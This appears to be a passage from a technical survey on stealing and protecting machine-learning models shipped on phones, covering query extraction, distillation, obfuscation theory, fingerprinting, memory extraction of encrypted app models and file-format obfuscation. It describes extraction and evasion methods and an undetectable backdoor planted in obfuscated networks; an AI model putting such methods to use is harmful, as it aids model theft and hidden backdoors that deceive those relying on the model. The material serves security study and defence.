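Zheng and colleagues gave their attacker the architecture of a synthetic block, the ability to submit any vectors within a size limit, and the block's complete output for the last position. A student using the tutoring app can only type text, which the tokenizer turns into vectors from a fixed list, and sees only the words that the whole stack produces. But if a company hid each block separately and left the values between them readable, the phone's owner would have almost exactly the access this attack requires.

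### What stops exact extraction at scale

Depth is the most serious obstacle. Recovering each layer requires an accurate copy of all the earlier ones, so errors and missing weights accumulate. Zheng and colleagues mention a concurrent attack on transformers with several layers, but it worked on small synthetic models, using 128-bit arithmetic and access to the final vectors at every position.

Low numerical precision makes this worse. In the one-neuron network, moving *x* from 2 to 2.00001 should raise the output from 1 to 1.00006. The common 16-bit format FP16 has no number between 1 and about 1.001, so a phone using it would return 1 and the attacker would see no change. A larger step would change the output, but in a big network it might also switch other neurons. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which studies how to read weights from a chip's power consumption, rules out the query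 attacks for its own 16-bit image networks partly for this reason. The BF16 result for a single block suggests that low precision is less of a barrier than it seemed, though no attack has overcome it for a whole model.

The number of queries is less of an obstacle than one might expect, because an attacker can run many copies of the app in parallel. The 2020 attack on the digit network used about 30 queries per parameter. At that rate, recovering the tutoring model's 0.6 billion parameters would take 18 billion queries, or about 11 years on a phone that answers 50 a second. A thousand copies would finish in four days. The attack on the eight-layer photograph classifier used about 37,000 queries per parameter, and at that rate the same thousand copies would need 14 years.

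Nonlinearities other than ReLU used to prevent these attacks. Now they mainly add work for the attacker, because each type of nonlinearity needs its own technique and a real language model combines several types.

*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Carlini and others recovered the output layer of commercial online language models from their answers. This layer turns an internal vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens. It can therefore produce only a small part of all conceivable lists of scores, and an attacker who collects enough of these lists can work out the layer's matrix, again up to a symmetry.

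### Training on the answers

A rival tutoring company that only wants a surrogate can run a few hundred thousand exercises through the app and train a model on the answers, without any of this mathematics. The method works for any architecture, depth or precision because it uses the original only as a source of training examples.

Training a surrogate takes fewer queries when the original model returns probabilities rather than only its chosen answer. Suppose the tutoring model fills a gap in a sentence with "happy" 60 per cent of the time, "glad" 30 per cent and "cheerful" 10 per cent. One query is enough to learn these proportions if the model returns its probabilities, but someone who sees only the chosen word has to repeat the query many times to estimate them. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the original's probability for word *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the surrogate's, training adjusts the surrogate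 to minimise −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *q<sub>i</sub>*, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

The attacker may not need realistic questions. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes an earlier attack that copied language classifiers using random inputs, and another that used a second network to generate the queries. Demonstrated attacks on larger language models have mostly targeted particular skills. *JudgeStealer* (2026) cites a 2023 attack that trained a small local model to imitate ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo on a specific task, and its own attack targets the ability to grade other models' answers. This evidence does not show that a small surrogate can learn everything a large model can do. But a tutoring app's model is small and has a narrow job, so it is easier to copy than a general chatbot.

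*Identified-Set Geometry* analyses what a company achieves by withholding some of the probabilities. If a service returns true probabilities for the five likeliest words and these add up to 98 per cent, the attacker is uncertain only about how the remaining 2 per cent is distributed. If it returns only relative scores, the attacker does not know that total either, so the uncertainty is greater. The size of this uncertainty does not show how well a surrogate will perform, because a model can learn a skill without closely matching the original's probabilities.

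### Queries that nobody counts

Besides withholding probabilities, an online service can monitor queries, because they all pass through its servers. A single query from someone copying a model usually looks harmless, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem, in which weak signals add up over many requests. A service that notices the pattern can slow the customer down or close the account. It can also set traps, such as the one *Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes for attacks on language models.

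None of these defences works when the phone is offline. The company could build a query counter into the app, but even perfect obfuscation would not protect the counter. The phone's owner can save a copy of the app's state, ask a question, restore the saved copy and ask the next one, so the counter never gets past one. They can also run many copies at once, each with its own counter.

The company can still decide what the obfuscated program returns. If the program includes the step that chooses each word, the phone's owner sees the finished text but not the word scores, which makes exact extraction much harder. This hinders a rival training a surrogate model less, because the rival can train on finished text and use the phone to generate as much of it as they want.

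## Whether the limits on hiding programs apply to network weights

A common argument runs from the impossibility of general obfuscation to the conclusion that nobody can hide a model on a user's device. It has two premises:

1. No obfuscator can achieve virtual black-box (VBB) security for every program.
2. A neural network is a program.

Barak and colleagues proved that every obfuscator fails on some programs. A trained network is a program, but it may not be one of those, so the proof does not rule out hiding a network's weights. Cryptographers can obfuscate some programs, such as a password check, under strong assumptions.

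### What the counterexample has that a classifier lacks

The program in Block's version of the proof tests other programs on a pair of secret numbers, and outputs a third secret when given its own code as input. If an attacker encoded an image classifier's code as a picture and submitted it, the classifier would only return a score for each label. A language model accepts code as text, but training it on students' sentences gives no reason to expect it to contain a secret pair of numbers and test submitted programs on them.

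For some small networks, the conclusion is false. Query attacks can recover a small ReLU network almost exactly, so an obfuscator could run such an attack and output the weights it finds. The result would satisfy the definition of VBB apart from tiny rounding errors, but anyone could read the secret, as with `keyByte`.

The tutoring model is too deep for the known query attacks to work, and nobody knows whether virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation is possible for it. In 2014, Bitansky and colleagues wrote that VBB obfuscators existed only for restricted and mostly simple classes of programs, and that researchers had little understanding of which other classes allow them. No published construction appears to cover realistic trained networks.

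The results on side information come closer to ordinary software, since a public base model is also side information. But the proofs by Goldwasser and Kalai and by Bitansky and colleagues require functions whose outputs look too random to compress into a program as small as the obfuscated one. A cipher has this property, but another language model can predict much of what the tutoring model writes. The last digits of the tutoring model's scores may look random, but nobody seems to have shown that a trained network's scores look random enough for these proofs.

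### Networks that defeat every obfuscator

The theorem does imply a weaker conclusion, that no obfuscator can achieve VBB for all neural networks. Barak and colleagues implemented their counterexample in threshold circuits with a constant number of layers, assuming that certain numbers are hard to factor. When the inputs are zeros and ones, a ReLU network can reproduce the output of such a circuit exactly.

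If a gate's threshold is *t* and *s* of its inputs are 1, two ReLU neurons can compute its output:

ReLU(*s* − *t* + 1) − ReLU(*s* − *t*)

For *t* = 2, this gives 2 − 1 = 1 with three active inputs, 1 − 0 = 1 with two, and 0 − 0 = 0 with one. Replacing every gate this way turns the counterexample into a network with a fixed number of layers.

Limiting the obfuscator to small or shallow networks would not help much. Barak and colleagues note that their counterexample is only about as complex as a pseudorandom function, so any class too simple to contain it would also exclude many useful cryptographic programs. They suggest looking for other kinds of restriction. A natural one for networks would be to require that the weights came from ordinary training on photographs or text, but a proof would need a precise mathematical property that all such networks share, and nobody has identified a suitable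 one.

A company's willingness to accept an obfuscated model that is occasionally wrong doesn't make general obfuscation possible either, because cryptographers have extended the impossibility proof to obfuscated circuits that are right only on most inputs, under a stronger assumption than the original proof needed.

### What iO would hide in a network

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct positive result: if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists for circuits, it can also be used to obfuscate neural networks. The procedure converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The final network only approximates the original, because the conversion has to round continuous numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues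 describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and by the estimate given earlier, an obfuscated tutoring model would take centuries to produce one piece of text.

Even if it were fast, iO would guarantee only that an attacker cannot tell which of several equivalent networks the company started from. For the one-neuron network in the previous section, iO would hide how the slope of 6 splits into an incoming and an outgoing weight, but not the slope itself or the position of the bend, which are what a thief needs.

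In a larger model, iO could hide the order of the neurons, neurons that never affect an answer, or whether the company had merged its adapter into the base model. But the guarantee applies only if the alternative networks give exactly the same output for every input, and rounding can prevent that. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100 each time, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Swapping two neurons can change the order of additions in the same way. The two networks then compute slightly different functions, so the guarantee does not cover them. Networks that calculate with whole numbers avoid this problem as long as the sums stay within range.

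iO might hide more than it guarantees for such pairs. It is also the best possible obfuscation, so if some equivalent program of similar size concealed the tutoring model's weights, iO with enough padding would conceal them equally well. For a small network that attackers can extract through queries, no such program exists. For a deep language model, nobody knows.

Hiding a network's internals also puts honest customers at risk. Kalavasis and colleagues imagine a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest consultancy. The consultancy adds a hidden check on the least significant digits of an application, so that an applicant who changes their stated salary by a tiny, carefully chosen amount always gets the loan.

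The check passes only if a public pseudorandom generator turns part of those digits into a number stored in the model. (It also requires a digital signature, so that one successful applicant cannot work out how to help others.) The generator turns 128 bits into 256, so the probability that it can produce a truly random stored number is at most 2<sup>128</sup>/2<sup>256</sup>, or 2<sup>−128</sup>. A model with a random stored number therefore almost certainly behaves like an honest model with no check, and iO makes the two indistinguishable. Replacing the random number with one that the generator can produce activates the backdoor, but the bank cannot tell the two kinds of number apart, so it cannot detect the backdoor even with the full code and weights.

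### Sixteen bytes and 600 megabytes

Much of the theory of obfuscation concerns short cryptographic keys, and weights differ from keys in ways that mostly favour the attacker. The table compares the two in the tutoring app. Its timings assume a processor that does a billion simple operations per second, a phone that normally writes 20 pieces of text per second, and vocabulary cards of 30 pieces each.

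| | AES key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 bytes | 600 megabytes |
| Copy with small errors | Decrypts nothing | Usually works almost as well |
| Effect of a hundredfold slowdown | 0.03 milliseconds for one 16-byte block | 2.5 minutes for one card |
| Public starting point | None | The base model, Qwen |
| Working program without the secret | Decrypts data encrypted with that key | Does everything customers pay for |

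A program that hides a short key can grow many times larger and still be small enough to use. The first white-box AES needed about 177 times as much table space as ordinary AES code, but its tables still took up less than a megabyte. The same factor would enlarge the tutoring model to 106 gigabytes. Slowness is also acceptable in a cipher if the app uses it only to unlock another key, whereas a language model uses nearly all its weights for every piece of text.

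Small errors matter even more in a cryptographic key, which is useless until every bit is correct. Suppose an attacker has an AES key with 13 of its 128 bits wrong and does not know which ones. There are about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> ways to choose 13 bits to flip, so trying them all at a billion per second would take almost seven years. If the attacker knows which 13 bits are doubtful, only 8,192 possibilities remain.

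An attacker can use slightly wrong weights without correcting them. Companies routinely introduce small errors through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. For example, rounding weights between −1 and 1 to 256 evenly spaced values changes each weight by up to 0.004. An attacker whose estimates are off by a similar amount will usually have a model about as good as the quantised one. They can also recover some of the lost quality by training the copy further on the app's answers.

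Some partial recoveries are much less useful. A network missing just one layer can produce nonsense, but the attacker still has most of the correct weights and can try to train the missing layer. Someone who has most of an AES key cannot recover the rest this way, because output from a nearly correct key looks as random as output from a completely wrong one.

The tutoring model started as a copy of Qwen, whose weights are public, and fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly. Before opening the app, an attacker can therefore use Qwen's weights as a first estimate and then look only for the differences. Even a perfect obfuscator could not remove this advantage, because the attacker gets Qwen's weights from somewhere else. The attacker has no similar estimate of the company's AES key, because the company picks it at random.

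A thief may not need to extract the weights, since they can copy the whole program and run it as it is, an attack called code lifting. Someone who copies a tutoring program this way has the product itself, while a copied decryption program is worth only as much as the data it can decrypt.

Working copies of models have leaked. In 2024, an anonymous user published a language model called miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It turned out to be a company's internal model, which the company had shared privately with early users (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*).

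### Shrinking a stolen model

Since hiding the weights does not stop copying, a company might hope that the model's size will. Some white-box ciphers rely on the size of their tables to hinder copying. Models are also large, without any special design.

But 600 megabytes takes only 48 seconds to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, which takes a little over three hours. The company also has to deliver the model to every paying customer, and a thief who copies it once moves no more data than a customer does, so the company cannot make copying impractical by choosing a larger model.

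Thieves can also shrink the model. Quantisation to four bits per weight would reduce the tutoring model to about 300 megabytes and the larger one to 35 gigabytes. Distillation, which trains a smaller network on the original's answers, can shrink it further if the thief needs only some of the model's abilities. Neither method works on a cipher's table, because approximate entries give wrong answers.

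The formal definition of incompressibility fits models poorly because it counts the inputs on which the smaller program disagrees with the original. An attacker who quantised a model that teaches Chinese vocabulary would change its scores slightly on almost every input, and so would fail by this standard even though the smaller copy taught about as well as the original. A useful definition for models would have to measure how well the smaller copy does its job, and trained networks often still do well after considerable shrinking.

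A company could make the file harder to shrink by adding a large random table and making the model depend on it. The table would have to affect the answers in a way that an attacker could not remove, so this approach again requires working obfuscation. The table would also make the app larger for every customer.

### Paid models that anyone can download

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose a format for models that people can download freely and run on their own machines, but that work properly only with the owner's permission. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", where loyal means that the model enforces the owner's rules. Using it would involve three steps:

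1. The user computes a short code *h*(*x*) from the input *x* and sends it to the owner.
2. The owner uses a secret key to turn the code into a permission token, perhaps for a fee.
3. The user's copy of the model checks the token and gives a good answer to *x* only if the token is valid.

This would let the tutoring company count queries again, which it cannot do in an ordinary offline app. But the student's phone would have to contact the company for every question, so the app would no longer work offline.

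Cheng and colleagues require that an attacker be unable to forge tokens or to build a separate model that answers new inputs well without them. Digital signatures prevent forgery even if the attacker can read all the code, because only the owner has the signing key. Preventing a separate model is much harder. If the program first checks the token and then runs an ordinary network, the attacker can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check so entangled with the network's calculations that removing it would take as much work as retraining the model.

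According to one theorem, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and secure signatures would together meet both requirements. To show that the network cannot be extracted, the proof compares the simple program with an equivalent one in which the check and the network are entangled. iO makes the obfuscated versions hard to tell apart, so a method that extracts the network from one should also work on the other. The proof assumes that extraction from the entangled version is impossible, but iO does not supply such a version, and nobody has shown that one exists for a realistic model.

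The theorem also cannot hold for every model. If the tutoring model's answers differ from those of the public Qwen model by no more than the error the definition allows, the attacker can present Qwen as the extracted model and win without opening the company's file.

Another of their theorems concerns how many authorised answers an attacker needs to learn the model. Up to a constant factor, the number

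(*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*<sup>2</sup>

is enough to reduce the average squared error to *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, given unlimited computing power. Here *d* is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the attacker's type of model is. If *d* is roughly the number of weights, 0.6 billion, and *ε* is 0.1, the result is about 60 billion answers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner must issue fewer tokens than this kind of bound. But staying below it does not make the model safe, because the bound covers the hardest model to learn of that type. A rival who starts from the same public base model might need only a few hundred thousand answers.

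Cheng and colleagues compare several practical designs. One spreads the token check through the network's layers and then applies ordinary code obfuscation. It adds almost no running time, but they acknowledge that it has no provable security and that a dedicated team would eventually break it. Other designs use a trusted execution environment or homomorphic encryption, which they estimate often makes calculations 1,000 to 100,000 times slower.

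OML 1.0, the version they developed and tested, is designed to catch people who use a model without permission, and does not hide the weights. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to particular secret questions, known as fingerprints. Companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and report each use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the secret response but has no record of permission for that query, its operator loses the deposit.

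A host that fails to report a share *α* of its queries has a probability of (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup> of escaping detection in *n* independent tests. If it hides 5 per cent of its queries, it has about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 tests. In experiments, Cheng and colleagues added around 1,000 fingerprints to a model with about 7 billion weights with little loss of accuracy. When the model contained no more than 2,000 fingerprints, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. If only half of the 100 test questions still work, a host that hides 5 per cent of its queries has about an 8 per cent chance of escaping detection.

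These calculations assume that the host does not try to suppress the fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues, who include several of the people behind OML, tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host that did. The host evaded every fingerprint test in eight schemes, and 94 and 65 per cent of the tests in the other two, while the model remained useful to ordinary customers. To strengthen fingerprints, *iSeal* (2025) proposes ones that only someone with a secret key can trigger, and tests them against fine-tuning and guessed keys.

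Even a reliable fingerprint would be of limited help to the tutoring company. The company could use it to identify a rival's app as a copy and take the rival to court. But a thief who has never signed a licence has no deposit to lose, and Cheng and colleagues note that distillation may remove the fingerprints.

### When raising the cost is enough

The best case for obfuscating weights is economic and does not depend on any of these proofs. A company only has to make stealing the model more expensive than the alternatives. If a rival could build an equally good tutoring model for $50,000 by collecting its own data and fine-tuning Qwen, an obfuscator that raises the cost of extraction to $60,000 removes the reason to steal. By this standard, a cipher's key needs much more protection than weights do, because the alternative to stealing a good key is to try 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, which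 is infeasible.

This argument works best for models that lose their value quickly. A model that detects this month's payment fraud may be nearly useless in six weeks, once fraudsters have changed their methods. If extracting the model takes three months, ordinary obfuscation is enough.

However, the cost of extraction is hard to predict, as the experiments with AI agents showed, and thieves can share it. If ten rivals split the $60,000, each pays $6,000, far less than the cost of building a model. Replacing a model is also less effective than replacing a key, because a new random key is unrelated to the old one, while companies often train a new model from the previous version. An attacker who has extracted the January weights can use them as the starting point for copying the April model, as they used Qwen for the January model.

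## Encrypted models in apps and how they have been extracted

Encrypting the model file is the simplest way to make a shipped model harder to steal. Since 2018, researchers have measured how many apps do this and how well it works. They found many models in unencrypted files and copied many of the encrypted ones from phones' memory.

### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose the tutoring company encrypts its model and sends the key from a server when a student first opens the app. The table shows what happens to the model from the download to the first vocabulary card.

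| Stage | What is on the phone | What a white-box attacker can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Download and storage | The encrypted file | Unreadable data |
| Key delivery | The key, or a program with the key built in | The key, unless white-box code or secure hardware hides it |
| Decryption | Parts of the model as they leave the cipher | The decrypted parts |
| Loading | The complete model in working memory | The architecture and all the weights |
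| Computation | The weights, intermediate results and any version adapted to the phone's processors | The weights, possibly in a different arrangement |

Encryption alone protects the model only during download and storage. A perfect white-box implementation of the cipher would also hide the key, but it would not hide the weights, because the app decrypts the model into memory every time it starts.

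Hiding the key is more useful in pay television than for an encrypted model, because a television key may also decrypt films that the broadcaster has not sent yet. A model's key may decrypt only one file, which the attacker already has.

The app could decrypt one layer at a time and erase it after use, so that the complete model is never in memory. An attacker could still copy each layer in turn. With a language model, the app would also have to decrypt nearly all the weights again for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. At two gigabytes per second, decrypting 600 megabytes takes 0.3 seconds, so a phone that normally generates 20 tokens per second would manage about three.

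### Counting the unprotected models

Xu, Liu and colleagues published the first large survey, *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2019; preprint 2018). They downloaded 16,500 popular Android apps, the top 500 free ones in each of Google Play's 33 categories. To find neural networks, they searched the apps' code for text typical of known machine-learning frameworks. In September 2018, 211 of the apps contained a neural network.

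The researchers could determine the level of protection for 120 models. Developers had obfuscated 47 of these (39.2 per cent), which here means only that they had removed readable text such as layer names. They had also encrypted 23 of the 47 (19.2 per cent of the 120). The remaining 73 models had neither protection.

Xu and colleagues counted a model as encrypted even if its developer had only changed the file format so that the usual framework could not read it, which probably inflates their figure for encryption. But they also failed to extract any model from most of the apps, possibly because some models were well hidden. The sample may therefore leave out the best-protected models, and the figure is probably too low in that respect. They knew of no framework that helped developers encrypt a model, so each company had to build its own protection.

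*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. The researchers identified encrypted models by their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a file's bytes are. Random data has an entropy of 8 bits per byte, and encrypted files come very close. Most readable model files scored between 3.5 and 7.5, so the researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99.

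By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41 per cent) left their models unprotected, so anyone who unpacked the app could take them. Protection was much more common in China, where 66 per cent of the machine-learning apps in the 360 Mobile Assistant store encrypted their models, compared with 26 per cent on Google Play.

### Taking encrypted models from memory

To test how well the encryption worked, Sun and colleagues then selected 82 apps and allowed two hours for each. They managed to start the function that used the model in 29 of them. Many of the others required something the researchers did not have, such as a local bank account. A deliberately simple tool that searched each app's memory recovered models from 18 of the 29 apps, or 62 per cent (the paper gives 66).

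The researchers favoured popular models and could test only apps they were able to operate, so this is not a reliable estimate for all encrypted models. The 11 failures are only weak evidence of good protection, since the researchers had not built the tool to defeat every defence. For some camera apps that load their models automatically, the whole extraction took less than an hour.

In 12 of the 15 cases described in detail, the tool found the decrypted model in memory that the app was about to free. The apps had finished with this copy but had not erased it. Erasing it earlier would give an attacker less time, although the runtime would still need the weights while the model was in use.

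Some companies had added further protection. A loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package. The tool still recovered the models, because the app had to remove both layers of encryption before it could use them. A malware scanner left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model expected as input. Its developers hoped that nobody could use the model without the list, but the researchers recovered the list from the running app.

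They also estimated what a thief could save. One supplier of face-recognition models charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline. Developing a comparable model might cost $772,040: $9,000 for labelling images, $38,040 for storage and computing, and $725,000 to pay five engineers for a year.

Sun and colleagues call their financial analysis subjective, and its result depends almost entirely on the number of engineers. It also measures the thief's savings rather than the owner's loss, which depends on how many customers the thief takes away. A company that fine-tunes a public base model may spend far less on development, so a thief would save less by stealing its model.

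The researchers told 12 large companies that their models had leaked. Five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

### Later attempts on a larger scale

Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a later study that searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. They also describe DeMistify, a tool that lets someone use a model without understanding its files. It finds the part of an app that calls the model and uses the app's own code to run it. This worked for 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83 per cent. As in code lifting, encryption makes little difference, because the app decrypts the model as it does in normal use.

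There is some evidence that unusual protection hinders standard tools. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, tried Sun and colleagues' method on several newer apps and found that it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. In some cases, the app used a decryption routine that the method did not recognise. In others, the recovered file lacked information on how to prepare the model's input or interpret its output, which the researchers worked out by watching the data the app exchanged with the model.

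THEMIS, a tool meant for app stores, adds watermarks to models in finished apps. It succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. It has to extract a model before marking it, so it must have extracted models from at least those 327 apps. But it handles readable models as well as encrypted ones, so these figures don't show how often it defeats encryption.

### What Apple offers

Developers no longer have to build all of this protection themselves. Apple's 2020 talk *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* presents encryption for Core ML, the company's framework for running models in apps. The developer requests a key from Apple, which keeps a copy on its servers, and Apple's development software encrypts the model. When the app first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key and stores it securely. After that, the phone can load the model without a connection.

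Apple promises that the compiled model stays encrypted in transit and in storage, and that the decrypted model exists only in memory. This protects it from someone who copies the app's files, but a white-box attacker can also look in memory. Developers have little extra work to do, because an app loads an encrypted model in the same way as any other built-in model, according to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*. But the phone has to fetch the key over the network when it loads the model, as a reply in the forum thread *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access* confirms. A student who installed the tutoring app at home and first opened it on a plane could not use it.

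Apple's model encryption uses AES and relies on FairPlay, the company's digital rights management system, to handle the key. FairPlay's code is heavily obfuscated, and Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, could not recover the key. But Pastuszak could take control of the running app, submit any input to the model and change its predictions, and concluded that this was enough to use other people's encrypted models.

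The attacker therefore used the model without learning the key that was supposed to protect it. Someone with this access could also collect the model's answers to train a surrogate model. The article describes no attempt to copy the decrypted weights from memory, so it is not evidence that Apple prevents such copying.

Apple leaves many of its own models readable. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's system software, including models that sort text messages and predict battery use. They found readable weights in 368 of them, with no encryption that their software could recognise.

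This count may be too high, because every sampled number was the same in 43 of the 281 raw weight files, so these files may not contain meaningful weights. Those 43 files held just over half of the 370 mebibytes of raw weight data. The count may also be too low, because the test for compiled models looked only for weights stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers and could miss compressed ones. The other 769 items are therefore not necessarily encrypted. Agyemang and colleagues reported three problems to Apple, none of which concerned the readable weights, and Apple replied that none of them crossed a security boundary. Apple may not consider a battery model worth hiding.

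### What Samsung and Google offer

Samsung Knox's 2021 white paper *Securing ML models* describes a system that also tries to keep keys off phones that an attacker controls. Each model has its own encryption key, which only a small program in the phone's TrustZone can unlock. Samsung's server gives this program the means to do so only after the phone has proved that it is genuine and running trusted software. Each model also comes with a list of the apps that may use it.

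Samsung Knox presents this as a defence against attackers who want to obtain the model and those who want to interact with it. The check on the phone's software is a real obstacle to the first group, since someone who installs a modified operating system should not receive a key. An attacker would instead have to take control without the check detecting it, perhaps through a flaw in the running system. The list of apps prevents a rival's app from using the model, but a customer can still collect answers through the permitted app.

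Samsung Knox's *Machine Learning and Neural Model encryption* says that the phone never stores the unencrypted model. According to the white paper, the keys are kept in TrustZone, but it does not state that the weights stay there while the model runs. *Encrypt and execute model*, also from Samsung Knox, says that system processes and hardware accelerators cache some information for speed, which suggests that part of the work happens outside TrustZone. Speed is a common reason for working outside it. Sun and colleagues found that 54 per cent of machine-learning apps used the graphics processor, which software inside a TEE such as TrustZone cannot easily use.

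Google restricts models mainly through the file format. TensorFlow Lite, the format that Android apps use most, lets an app run a model but not train or change it. Google imposed this limit to prevent attacks, according to Huang, Zhang and colleagues, but THEMIS gets around it by rebuilding the model in an editable form.

Google has also shipped a security model in a readable file. SafetyCore, an Android service introduced in November 2024, checks images on the phone for nudity so that Google Messages can blur those that contain it. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found the model among the service's downloaded files. They converted it into a form that let them calculate which small changes to an image would mislead it, and used such changes to evade detection.

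Guyomard and colleagues argue that encrypting the file would not have been enough. The phone has to pass the decrypted model to the software that runs it, and someone with full control of the phone can copy it at that moment. Most of this software is open source, so an attacker can easily find where this happens.

### One extraction, every phone

A person who wants to send an image past SafetyCore can extract the model from their own phone and prepare the image there, without touching the recipient's phone. If both phones have the same version of the model, an image that fools one copy will also fool the other.

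Agyemang and colleagues observed this with Apple's message filter for Indian English. Adding invisible characters changed how the filter classified 13 of 20 test messages. Copies of the filter from iPhone software, iPad software and a test device were identical and gave exactly the same outputs for the altered messages.

The damage can also spread between companies, because many buy their models from the same suppliers. Sun and colleagues found one model, which checks whether a camera is looking at a live person, in 81 apps. They recovered models from 18 apps, but other apps used the same models with the same protection, so the extractions affected 347 apps in total. An attacker who wants one of these models can target whichever app is easiest to extract it from.

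The tutoring company has a similar problem if it ships the same weights for several kinds of phone. Samsung's protection works only on Samsung phones, so an attacker can install the app on another phone with weaker protection.

A company can limit some of the damage by giving each customer a slightly different model. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a method called VeilNN, which adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, makes small changes to the weights, and inserts, splits or merges layers. Across four types of attack, these differences reduced the success of misleading inputs prepared on another device by 49 per cent on average, and by 81 per cent in the best case.

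Some of the same researchers report a better result with a simpler method, BMO, in *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). BMO separates each row of a weight matrix into a length and a direction. It adds random noise to the largest components of the direction and then restores the original length. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If the noise changes 0.8 to 0.9, restoring the length gives (2.77, 4.16).

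The noise is meant to change which inputs mislead the model while leaving its answers to ordinary inputs almost unchanged. In the experiments, BMO stopped 69 per cent of attacks prepared on another device, compared with 22 per cent for the best earlier defence. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about one percentage point. The company has to calculate each variant only once, without retraining the model.

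An attacker may be able to undo the variation by collecting many copies. If the noise in each copy is independent, averaging a hundred copies reduces it to about a tenth, which brings the attacker close to the original weights. Both papers consider this threat. To counter it, VeilNN also changes the layers, so that the weights in different copies are harder to match up.

A shared public base model may be another weakness. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) carried out the previously mentioned attack on Android apps through the apps' public base models, without using the apps' exact weights. Small differences between customers' copies might not stop such an attack.

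Variants are also harder to distribute. App stores normally send every customer the same package, but the tutoring company would have to prepare a separate 600-megabyte file for each student. It could not have the phone add the noise instead, because the phone would first have to receive the original weights.

None of this makes the model harder to steal. Each of BMO's variants works almost as well as the original, which makes it useful to customers but also means that a rival tutoring company needs to steal only one.

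## Hiding a model's structure in obfuscated formats and compiled code

Encryption protects a model only until the app decrypts it. Other defences are meant to make the model hard to understand or reuse even after an attacker gets an unencrypted copy. Some disguise the contents of the model file, and others replace the file with compiled code.

### What an ordinary model file contains

A TensorFlow Lite (TFLite) file follows a public schema, so free software can convert it into readable text. The text lists each layer's type and settings, how the layers connect, and the name and shape of every array of numbers. For example, an array called "dense_1/kernel" with 500 × 3,200 entries holds the weights of a layer with 3,200 inputs and 500 outputs. The file also contains the weights themselves.

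Like THEMIS, the tool REOM gets around TFLite's ban on training and changing models. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, it converted 92.6 per cent of 244 TFLite models from real apps into a format that supports training.

### Five changes to one file

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that disguises a TFLite file and builds a modified TFLite library to run it. The tool makes five changes.

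Renaming gives each layer a random name. A convolution, which slides small filters across an image, might become "Tozwyu". The next convolution gets a different name, so the file no longer shows that the two layers have the same type. The modified library contains a copy of the convolution code under each new name.

Parameter encapsulation moves each renamed layer's weights from the model file into that layer's compiled code. Someone who opens the file can see that a layer named "Tozwyu" turns one array into another, but won't find its weights.

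Structure obfuscation replaces the shape of each layer's output with a false one, either random or as large as the largest in the network. The modified library ignores the false shapes when it runs the model.

Shortcut injection adds false connections between layers, and extra-layer injection adds dummy layers that run but never affect the model's answer. With 30 shortcuts and 30 dummy layers, the average structural similarity between the original and disguised networks fell to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical. The most complex network still scored 0.92.

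The researchers tested ten image models against three format converters, a program that reads the file directly, and the attack by Huang and Chen that looks for a similar public model. Without obfuscation, the converters and the file reader each worked on nine or ten models, and the search for public models identified eight. With all five changes, none of the attacks worked on any model.

Each change on its own stopped the converters and the file reader, even renaming, which leaves the weights unchanged. These tools probably failed because they could not process an unfamiliar file. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reverse-engineer the modified library, but expect this to take considerable manual work.

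### Recording the weights as the layers run

A year later, largely the same group automated that work with DLModelExplorer, an attack tool described in *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The tool exploits a weakness in renaming. The library must use a layer's name to find the code that runs it, so an attacker can use the same random name to find that code.

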